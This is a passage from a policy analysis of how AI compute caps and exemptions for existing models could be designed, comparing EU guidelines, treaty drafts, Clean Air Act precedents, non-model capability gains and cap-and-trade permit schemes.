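An AI system's risk can change even when nobody has modified it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set its alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update isn't a substantial modification. But the second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and its alarms may become less reliable. A rule applied to each system separately would not catch this change in risk.

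### One third of the original training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The broader principle is that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is an indicator of such a change.

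The Commission chose a fraction because a given amount of extra data costs more to process in a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Further training usually leaves *P* unchanged, so a third more compute means about a third more data. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and an outsider could therefore train it on nearly 5 trillion more before becoming a provider. The European Commission intends this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, and in 2025 it expected few modifications to qualify.

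A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is in the Act's most demanding category, for models with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an outsider who knew that total could add about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but if the developer kept it secret and the outsider couldn't estimate it, the limit would be only about 3.3 × 10^24.

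A modifier that passes the limit becomes a new provider, but for most models it has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and secure the modified model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model still counts as the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the large pre-training run, even if the developer doubles the training compute. The guidelines explicitly apply this to models that were on the market before August 2025, so later training by the developer doesn't bring forward their 2027 deadline. Even a smaller model that the developer derives from the old one may count as the same model.

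The developer must keep a running total of the model's compute, because a model that passes 10^25 FLOP at any point in its life is presumed to have systemic risk. DeepSeek could add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-V3 before passing that threshold. But a model that started above 10^25 FLOP has no further compute threshold to cross. The one-third guideline therefore has a serious gap as a test for ending exemptions, since the company best placed to improve an old model is usually its original developer.

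### A fixed allowance and a running total

Scher and colleagues allow the same amount of further training for every existing model. Their draft counts any training of an AI created before the agreement as post-training, even if the developer repeats the whole of pre-training on the old weights. No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. A run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list.

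Passing this limit breaks the agreement rather than turning an old model into a new one, so the owner can't give up the exemption and accept heavier duties, as it could in Europe. The limit can also make it better for a company to abandon a small old model and start again. If the old model was trained on 10^23 FLOP, the company may double that total in one run, but it may train a new model from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP.

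Aguirre's rule in Keep the Future Human has no separate allowance for changes to a model. He adds the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the data to all the compute already used to make the model. If his ban applies to older models at all, it covers a model once this total passes 10^27 FLOP.

Aguirre also counts the training of any larger model that supplied data for a smaller one. Suppose a company uses the answers of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a new model, using another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Aguirre would put the new model's total at about 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission leaves out the larger model's training, and Scher and colleagues count only the operations in the new run, which is just below their cap of 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's accounting is the only one of the three that adds an exempt model's training compute to the total of a smaller model trained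 on its data.

Under Aguirre's full definition, a developer would have to trace every computation that could have affected the result, stopping only where a person had significantly changed the input. A laboratory could do this approximately for its own models, but a small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model on text from the internet could not tell how much of that text came from other AIs.

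### What each rule allows for two models

DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is a suitable smaller model. The larger is Osprey, a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Further training allowed for DeepSeek-V3 | Further training allowed for Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for outside modifiers | 10^24 FLOP, or 33% of the original | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 33% |
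| Scher and colleagues, per run | 10^23 FLOP, or 3% | 10^23 FLOP, or 0.02% |
| Aguirre, in total | 9.97 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 330 times the original | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 100% |

The one-third test allows larger modifications to larger models. Someone modifying Osprey could use 55 times as much computing as DeepSeek used to train its whole model, without becoming a provider. This may not matter much for the test's purpose, which is to decide who has to write the documentation. If a treaty used the same test alongside a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Osprey's owner could add about 170 times as much training as anyone could lawfully put into a new model, which would make the exemption worth far more than the old weights.

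The fixed allowance of 10^23 FLOP gives the smaller model more room in proportion to its size. If fine-tuning typically takes 1% of the original compute, it would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, well within the limit, and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for Osprey, 50 times the limit. Osprey's owner could still repair specific faults but could hardly repeat the model's usual post-training. Scher and colleagues probably intend this, since they aim to stop large modifications.

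Aguirre's cap on total compute also leaves more room for the smaller model, because Osprey has already used half of its allowance. But the cap is so high that it hardly restrains either model. Running at half their peak speed, Heron's 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to use the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Osprey has left.

### Many small changes

An owner can avoid a limit on each run by making many short runs. The definitions and the training article in Scher and colleagues' draft limit a "training run" but contain no rule for adding successive runs together. At the 8-bit speeds the drafters use, 16 H100s outside any monitored facility can perform about 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, just below the level at which a run needs approval. If the owner saved the model every weekend and began a new run on Monday, 52 apparently lawful runs would add up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training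 in a year, five times the limit.

Inspectors could argue that a series of weekly training runs is one run with pauses. They would have a good case if the data and settings stayed the same, but a weaker one if each week's training had its own purpose. Larger clusters are easier to control because inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and can refuse a later one in the series. A drafter could remove the problem by capping total training since the treaty began instead of capping each run.

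The one-third guideline has a similar weakness. It refers to the compute for "the modification" and does not specify whether a company's successive modifications add up. It is weaker still when the model changes hands. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last version would have used 2.2 times the original training compute, and no company would have passed one-third. Even if each company's 30% were measured against the original model, the total would reach 1.9 times the original compute.

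Aguirre's total includes every small change automatically. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification refers to "a change", but it compares the system with the one first assessed for conformity, so an authority could reasonably judge several updates together. CERRE takes this view of systems that learn continuously, whose changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

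### Old power plants

American air pollution law has a rule of this kind. When Congress exempted old power plants, it assumed that they would gradually close or modernise. New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large plant or makes a "major modification" to an old one, and to fit modern pollution controls as part of the work. A federal appeals court explained in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) that Congress had not meant to give old plants "perpetual immunity".

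The statute defines a modification as "any physical change", or a change in how the plant operates, that increases emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) narrowed this definition to exclude small increases, such as less than 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Owners and regulators have fought over the exclusion for routine work for decades, because a company that routinely replaces worn parts can keep a plant running almost indefinitely.

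The first important case concerned a coal plant in Port Washington, Wisconsin, whose five units dated from 1935 to 1950. The owner wanted to replace large worn-out components to keep the plant running for about two more decades, and it called the work routine. In *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's finding that the work was not routine, which the agency had based on the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. But the court rejected the agency's emissions forecast, which assumed that the renovated plant would run at full capacity all the time. The five factors gave the EPA flexibility but made it hard for a plant manager to predict whether a project would count as routine.

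In 1999 the government sued seven utility companies over work they had treated as maintenance. Under a new administration, the EPA then issued a 2003 rule that would have replaced the five factors with a numerical limit, exempting work that replaced equipment with an equivalent if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. Critics pointed out that an owner could rebuild a unit in five steps, each within the limit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *New York v. EPA* (2006) because Congress had written "any physical change", which clearly covers replacing a fifth of a unit. Lawmakers who want a numerical limit for AI models should therefore put it in the statute, or at least authorise the regulator to set one.

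The next dispute was about how to measure an increase in emissions. Duke Energy had replaced or redesigned boiler tubes in 29 projects between 1988 and 2000. The plants didn't pollute more per hour afterwards, but they could run for more hours. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could count annual emissions. An AI regulator faces a similar choice between measuring a model's test scores and measuring its total use, since its owner can use it for far more work without its scores changing.

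Changes of ownership created another gap. In 2013 two appeals courts ruled that companies that had bought old plants were not liable for earlier owners' failure to get permits for modifications. One court also held that the government could not get an order making former owners fix plants they no longer owned. If AI law copied this, a developer could overtrain an exempt model, sell the weights and leave the regulator with nobody to hold responsible. This is another reason to tie an owner's duties to the weights.

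### What the exemption did to plants and emissions

Old power plants stayed in service much longer than Congress had expected. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that, in 2010, units that had started up by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. These figures don't show how many of the old units would have closed without the exemption.

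In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied 44 utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but found no significant effect on emissions. The increase in age supports the suspicion that owners kept old plants to avoid the cost of new ones.

The threat of losing an exemption also discouraged owners from modifying existing plants. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that New Source Review reduced modifications to factories in New York State but did little to hasten closures. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that investment fell at vulnerable coal plants when the government enforced the rule more strictly, but detected no effect on fuel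 use or emissions.

Enforcement may still have reduced pollution in another way. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov found in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (2009) that plants at higher risk of a lawsuit cut their emissions shortly before the government sued in 1999. Together, these studies are better evidence that the exemption kept old equipment in use and discouraged investment than that it increased total pollution.

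### Software that changes every week

Owners of exempt AI models would probably also have an incentive to stretch the exemption, and a cap on new training would strengthen that incentive. A utility could build a new plant if it paid for the pollution controls. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the owner of an exempt frontier model could not lawfully build a successor at any price, so the owner would benefit from any improvement it could describe as maintenance.

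The case for exempting maintenance is weaker for models than for power plants. A plant that never replaced its corroded boiler tubes would eventually stop, but weights don't wear out, so Heron would give the same quality of answers in ten years without further training. Its owner would have good reasons to update it, such as a newly discovered way around its safeguards or outdated knowledge, but wouldn't need to update it just to keep it running. A regulator could therefore allow much less than the EPA did without forcing anyone to shut down.

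Case-by-case judgement would work far worse for models than for power plants because models change more often. The government sued Duke in 2000 over 29 projects carried out over twelve years, and the parties settled in 2015. A developer that updates a model every week makes 29 changes in about seven months. By the time a court ruled on the first change, the model would have gone through hundreds of versions.

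The old version of a model still exists after a change, so an inspector can load Heron's registered weights and run the same test on both versions, which is impossible with a rebuilt boiler and the one it replaced in 1977. If the changes exceed what the exemption allows, the owner can restore the old version within hours. Measuring the change is harder for models than for boilers, because a chimney sensor can measure tons of sulphur dioxide but no instrument measures overall capability. Owners can also improve a model without changing its weights, which a limit on training would not cover.

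If a model is updated weekly, the regulator could set one compute allowance for all training after the cut-off date, and the owner would deduct each update from it. If each update took 2 × 10^21 FLOP, an allowance of 10^23 FLOP would last 50 weeks. The regulator would not need to decide whether any single update was routine. It could compare the current version with the registered one every few months.

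The rules for safety repairs are the hardest to get right. The studies of factories and power plants suggest that owners avoid useful changes that might end their exemption, and a developer with little of its allowance left might likewise delay an urgent repair. The regulator could give repairs a separate allowance, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary improvements as repairs, much as utilities described rebuilding as maintenance. Repairs would therefore need the same tests as under a deployment-only permit.

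## How exempted models become more capable without large-scale retraining

A limit on further training keeps Heron's weights close to their state on the cut-off date, but Heron can still become more capable. Its owner can write better instructions, connect it to new software or let it work longer on each question without changing the registered file. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains". The paper argues that tests before release become less informative as such gains grow, because a developer can't foresee everything that others will build around its model.

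### Ways to improve a frozen model

*Prompting* means changing the model's input text, and it costs almost nothing. For instance, a user can add a few solved examples or ask the model to work step by step.

*Scaffolding*, also called a harness, is the software around a model. It can let the model run programs, search the web, keep notes and check its own work, which turns a chatbot into an agent that completes long tasks. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw, according to Goemans and colleagues. Anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public.

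*Inference scaling* means spending more computation on each answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) divides it into reasoning for longer, producing many complete answers and choosing among them, and searching through partial answers. These methods fail in different ways, so the same extra computation can help a lot with one and hardly at all with another.

An owner can also split a job among many copies of a model, but running more copies and letting each reason for longer compete for the same chips. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, a data centre can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The owner of an exempt cluster would have to choose between running many copies at ordinary capability and running fewer, more capable ones.

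*Light further training* does change the weights, but it can fit within a post-training limit. It also improves some of the other methods. Longer reasoning barely improved early language models until developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A model frozen before that training would gain less from longer reasoning than one frozen after it.

### Expressing gains as training compute

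*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a new technique, and a model of the same family would need an estimated compute *C′* to reach that score without it. The gain is *C′/C*, so a gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as multiplying training compute by five.

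The estimates come from published papers, not new experiments. Many are only minimums, because an improved small model had beaten a larger one by an unknown margin.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
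| Agent software | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Heron's owner could do any of the training in this table without exceeding the 10^23 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last row would take the most, about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

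But the owner of a leading model of late 2026 can't get most of these gains again, because the model already reasons step by step, uses tools and follows instructions. The last row also shows a problem with the unit. A gain of 3,900 on one skill can come with no gain on others, whereas more training compute improves nearly everything a model does.

### Newer measurements

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, an early model trained to reason at length, on three benchmarks of science and mathematics. A frozen GPT-4o could not have achieved all of that gain, because OpenAI also gave o1 new training.

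In a separate analysis, Ord tried to split the gains of reasoning models between the new training and the longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, training added 9 percentage points and longer reasoning added 15. On a mock version of an American mathematics competition, training added 4 points and longer reasoning added 45. This split somewhat overstates the contribution of longer reasoning, because the training taught the models to use the extra time well.

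Results for scaffolding vary much more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a more general one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These gaps mainly show how much a badly matched scaffold can lower a model's score, so they don't show how much a future scaffold could improve a model that already has a good one.

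*Harness-Zero* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with an improved one across six settings without changing any weights. The improved scaffold raised the average score from 68.6% to 78.1%. When a second copy of the same model watched the work and decided when to step in, the average reached 81.1%. Because the adviser was no stronger than the model it advised, the gain came entirely from how the two copies worked together and the guidance they had.

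*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds and found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But the scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. For the owner of an exempt cluster, halving token use doubles the work the same chips can do, even if the test score doesn't change.

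Some of the variation between studies is noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but chance alone could account for about two.

Even a large difference between two setups can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 70% on the standard setup of a reasoning test and 100% on a setup adapted for that model. The two scores alone don't show what caused the difference, which could be instructions, memory, tools or computation. They also don't show whether the adapted setup added ability or the standard one hindered the model. And because 100% is the maximum score, the test can't show how much more the adapted setup would help on harder problems. Still, a regulator who used only the standard setup would miss almost a third of what the model could do on this test.

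### Passing abilities to a new model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An exempt model far above the cap can be the teacher for a new model below it, so the new model benefits from computation done before the treaty began.

Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10 for a small model that learned from a larger one's detailed explanations, at about 2.5% of the cost of the small model's original training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) collected further examples in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, including a comparison in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They suggest that regulators plan for savings of up to about tenfold. They based this figure partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, which is a loose guide to training compute, and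 their examples date from 2024 or earlier.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and so reach near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. It gives no figure for the saving, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. It adds that a laboratory still needs a minimum amount of computing to distil effectively.

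If the saving is tenfold, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25. That is well above DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 but below Heron's 3 × 10^25, so students would not catch up with the best exempt teachers in a single step. The cap would nevertheless in effect be ten times higher than stated.

Repeated rounds of training might improve exempt models further. Ord describes a loop that DeepMind used in AlphaGo Zero, its system for playing the board game Go. The model guided a search through possible moves, and the search chose better moves than the model could alone. The developers then trained the model to predict the search's choices, which improved the next search, and repeated the process. A developer could try the same with language by letting an exempt model reason for a long time, training a student model on the best answers, and then letting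 the student reason for a long time too. This should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, the student could also learn the teacher's mistakes in each round.

### A training cap to match Heron after two years

Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

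An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so if Heron's owner used 100 times as much computation on each answer, the rule would give a gain of 10^1.4, or about 25 times. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual computation performs like one trained with about 10^27. The 0.7 comes from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed.

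Suppose that two years of improvements to Heron's scaffolding, inference and prompting together have the same effect as multiplying its training compute by some factor. The amount of training compute a new model would need to match Heron then depends on whether training methods also improve. The table uses the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, which compounds to ninefold over two years. It assumes that people use the new model with software from the cut-off date.

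| Heron's total gain over two years | Cap needed if training methods stand still | Cap needed if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 times | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 times | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

If Heron made a tenfold gain and training methods did not improve, the cap would have to be 300 times higher than 10^24 FLOP for a new model to match it. If methods improved threefold a year, Heron would need a ninefold gain to keep its original lead.

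DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller lead. If methods improved at that rate and DeepSeek-V3 did not improve, a lawful new model would match it after one year. A tenfold gain for DeepSeek-V3 would delay this by about two years.

The assumption about software matters a great deal because new models can use better scaffolds too. If a scaffold helps Heron and its rivals equally, their relative positions don't change, and the first row is the right one for comparing them. The other rows would still matter for safety, because the drafters chose 10^24 FLOP to keep AI below a certain level of ability, and Heron would rise further above that level whatever its rivals did.

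Multiplying separate gains together is also risky, because two techniques, such as a better prompt and a better scaffold, may prevent the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found techniques that worked well in combination, but did not know how large the total gain could become or how it would change for bigger models.

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model runs. Heron's owner probably couldn't afford to use 100 times the usual computation for millions of customers, but a government looking for one flaw in a power grid's software might gladly pay for that much computation.

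### Whether the gains level off

Critics of this worry argue that the underlying model limits what anyone can build around it. Goemans and colleagues take the objection seriously and note that many of the most impressive agents, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the critics are right, Heron would improve for a while and then stop, and a regulator could allow a margin for that improvement.

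There is decent evidence that models can become more capable without large-scale retraining by using more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is usual for a model's size can replace about 100 times more training. Most abilities stop improving after that, but mathematics and coding improve for longer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that inference will show diminishing returns similar to those of training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a mathematical model, that the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as the task gets harder and depends on a reliable way to judge the answers.

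Scaffolds also seem to matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles coding results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range narrowed partly because the newer models had less room to improve. But switching from the worst scaffold to the best eliminated 30% of the older model's failures and only 16% of the newer models' failures. The 16% may overstate the scaffold's effect, because the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the others include scores from Opus 4.5.

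*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience data, found that the scaffold had no significant effect on an Opus model's performance. Better prompts did help, so even recent models could still improve without retraining.

*Harness-Zero* found a 12.5-point improvement with fixed weights. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model, and that researchers were quickly finding ways past earlier plateaus. Goemans and colleagues expect simple aids to add less as models improve, but think that elaborate systems with many agents and tools could add more. They also note that even if the most an expert can get from a model stays fixed, cheaper and better scaffolds let more people reach that level.

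The general pace of AI progress doesn't show how quickly a single frozen model would improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models, but that trend compares successive new models and combines the effects of longer inference and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

A direct test would run the same model every year with the best software available at the time. None of these studies did this. Gains seem likely to level off for most everyday uses. That seems less likely for mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded and the model can keep trying. Hacking is also one of the abilities that regulators most want to contain.

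### Capping computation at the time of use

A cap on inference addresses the problem most directly. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes limiting an AI system to 10^20 FLOP/s and limiting the total computation behind any single output, including the model's training, to 10^27 FLOP.

Those limits are far too high to stop a frozen model from becoming more capable. Heron's owner could use another 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP on one output, which would take 112 days at the maximum speed. By comparison, if Heron uses 10^12 FLOP per token, a thousand-token answer takes 10^15 FLOP, and an answer using 10,000 times as much compute takes 10^19. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 21 minutes at half their top speed, or in a few hours at the lower efficiency common in inference. An unmonitored cluster could therefore produce answers with far more compute than usual, as long as the model fits on it.

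A much lower cap would cover these answers, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary work. The total for one output is also hard to define. Aguirre's count stops when a person significantly changes the material, so an operator could divide a long project into stages and have someone edit the material between them.

Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert unusually heavy inference into equivalent training and add it to the model's total. A small model run with enough extra inference would then cross a training threshold. The basic difficulty with such rules, according to Ord, is that a threshold that includes inference depends on how each person uses a model, while a training threshold identifies dangerous models themselves. The same copy of DeepSeek-V3 could move from below the threshold to above it within a day.

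Someone would also have to monitor how the models are used. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for sudden increases in computation together with signs of dangerous content, but they doubt that this would always distinguish misuse from legitimate heavy use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that rules about large training runs have the advantage of burdening a few rich companies and leaving users alone. Monitoring inference loses much of that advantage.

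In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the time of use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. These tools may be good enough for a domestic licence, but a treaty between the United States and China would need something stronger, such as inspectors with physical access to the machines.

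### Testing exempt models again

Under periodic retesting, a regulator would repeat its safety tests on an exempt model with the latest software and withdraw or restrict the model if it had become too dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend reassessing models whenever new techniques appear, and suggest watching agent leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for them. Because nobody can find the most that a model could ever do, they propose that testers estimate what someone could get it to do with a certain budget and amount of time.

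A model's test result depends on which scaffold the testers choose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds ranked the same models similarly. The reliability score was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure was very uncertain. The paper recommends testing with several scaffolds. A regulator would want each model's best result across them, since an attacker would use whichever scaffold works.

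Testers will still miss some things. A government might combine a model with secret data on software flaws or weapons that ordinary evaluators can't access. A model could also pass its tests and become dangerous a month later because somebody published a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protections apply before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous. The buffer should cover the improvement the regulator expects before the next test. For example, if the regulator expected a fivefold gain within a year, it could check how models trained with five times the compute perform and treat the exempt model as if it already performed that well.

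Retesting works well for closed models because the owner can stop serving one that fails. It is much less useful for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, which nobody can recall, although a failed test could at least prompt a warning to likely victims.

### Limiting research, students and new training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research into methods for creating frontier models. The restriction excludes methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting, so most work on scaffolding would probably stay legal. Yet Scher and colleagues warn that a major innovation in using inference could endanger the agreement.

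Extending the ban to scaffolding would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Many more programmers can build an agent, and often do so as part of an ordinary job. *Mingbird* (2026) also lists several systems that search for better scaffolds automatically. A narrower ban on publishing scaffolds for hacking might be workable, but it would do little about general-purpose scaffolds that are also good at hacking.

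Distillation is easier to restrict because it involves training. Under Aguirre's accounting, any student whose teacher exceeds the cap would exceed it too. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either regulating every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for all students. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the second option would limit students to 10^23 FLOP.

Both options work only if inspectors know that a teacher model was used. A company could train on the outputs of a model it never released, or buy a dataset without asking where the text came from. Scher and colleagues' proposal would partly address this by requiring anyone planning a run large enough to need approval to show inspectors all the training data. The technical body could also leave distillation off its list of approved methods. Inspectors would still have trouble recognising a teacher's answers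 once someone had rewritten them or mixed them with human text.

Finally, a regulator could lower the training cap as methods improve. Under the same draft, the head of the technical body can do this immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A lower cap compensates for better training methods and makes student models weaker. It doesn't affect what people build around Heron, because Heron's training is over. To restrain exempt models, the lower cap would have to apply to running a model as well as training it, as it does in Miotti's treaty.

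## Sharing out compute permits by past use

Most of the caps in the treaty drafts limit a single training run, so a hundred companies could each train a model just below the cap. A government that also wanted to limit the total could set an annual quantity of training and divide it into permits. If each permit covered 10^24 FLOP and the regulator issued 80 a year, companies could together use 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year for training. Under this system, which economists call cap-and-trade, a company that trained more than its permits covered would pay a penalty, and one with spare permits could sell them.

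Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a version in which riskier developers need more permits. Evaluators might give a company with strong safeguards a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one 1.5, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would require 80 permits from the first company and 150 from the second. This rewards safety work, but it also loosens the cap, because if every company earned a multiplier of 0.8, 80 permits would cover training that would otherwise need 100.

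Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and rising penalties instead of watching every run. If audits caught one evader in ten, the fine would have to exceed ten times the price of the missing permits to make cheating unprofitable.

### Ways to hand out the permits

Suppose three companies used 60, 30 and 10 units of computing last year, and the regulator sets a cap of 80. Allocation by past use, which climate economists simply call grandfathering, follows the formula

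permits = reduction factor × historical use

The reduction factor is 80/100, or 0.8, so the companies receive 48, 24 and 8 permits. If the smallest company doubles its use to 20 before the regulator fixes the baseline, total use rises to 110, the factor falls to about 0.727, and the companies receive about 43.6, 21.8 and 14.5. The small company gains 6.5 permits, and its rivals lose the same number between them. If the regulator repeats the allocation every year, the small company will have gained 65 permits after a decade by using ten extra units of computing before the baseline was fixed.

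An efficiency benchmark allocates permits by how much a company produces, regardless of how much computing it used. If the three companies answered 50, 30 and 20 billion questions and the benchmark is 0.8 units per billion questions, they receive 40, 24 and 16 permits. The small company needs only 10, so it can sell 6.

| Rule | Company that used 60 | Company that used 30 | Company that used 10 |
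|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Past use, after the smallest doubles its use | 43.6 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| Benchmark | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Equal shares | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Auction | What it buys | What it buys | What it buys |

A treaty could also apply equal shares to states, or to people, with each government receiving permits in proportion to its population.

### American sulphur dioxide permits

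The best-known evidence comes from the United States, which began trading permits for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, in 1995. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that from 2000 the programme capped about 3,200 generating units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Power plants' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. The programme cost 15% to 90% less than requiring each plant to install specific equipment would have.

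The permits account for only part of the early reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third to railway deregulation, which had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Compliance was nearly complete, but every plant had a continuous emissions monitor and faced a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and nothing comparable yet exists for AI chips.

The government gave the permits away. According to Choices (2005), a plant's allocation depended on its share of heat input (roughly, the fuel it burned) in 1985–87, plus various bonuses. Congress passed the law in 1990, after those years had passed, so owners couldn't earn more permits by burning more coal. Plants that burned dirty coal got no more permits per unit of heat input than plants that burned clean coal, which made the formula partly a benchmark. An AI regulator could similarly base permits on the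 number of questions a company answered instead of the FLOP it used to answer them.

Free permits won over the utilities, which would have opposed an auction. Schmalensee and Stavins add that nobody expected the permits to produce windfall profits, because regulators set electricity prices based on costs and would pass the savings on to customers. No regulator sets the price of a chatbot subscription, so an AI company could keep the savings as profit.

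The sulphur market collapsed after court decisions and new regulations. Permit holders had little legal basis for complaint, because Congress had written into the statute that a permit was not a property right. An AI permit law should include the same provision, or permit holders could claim compensation if the cap is tightened.

### Over-allocation and windfalls in Europe

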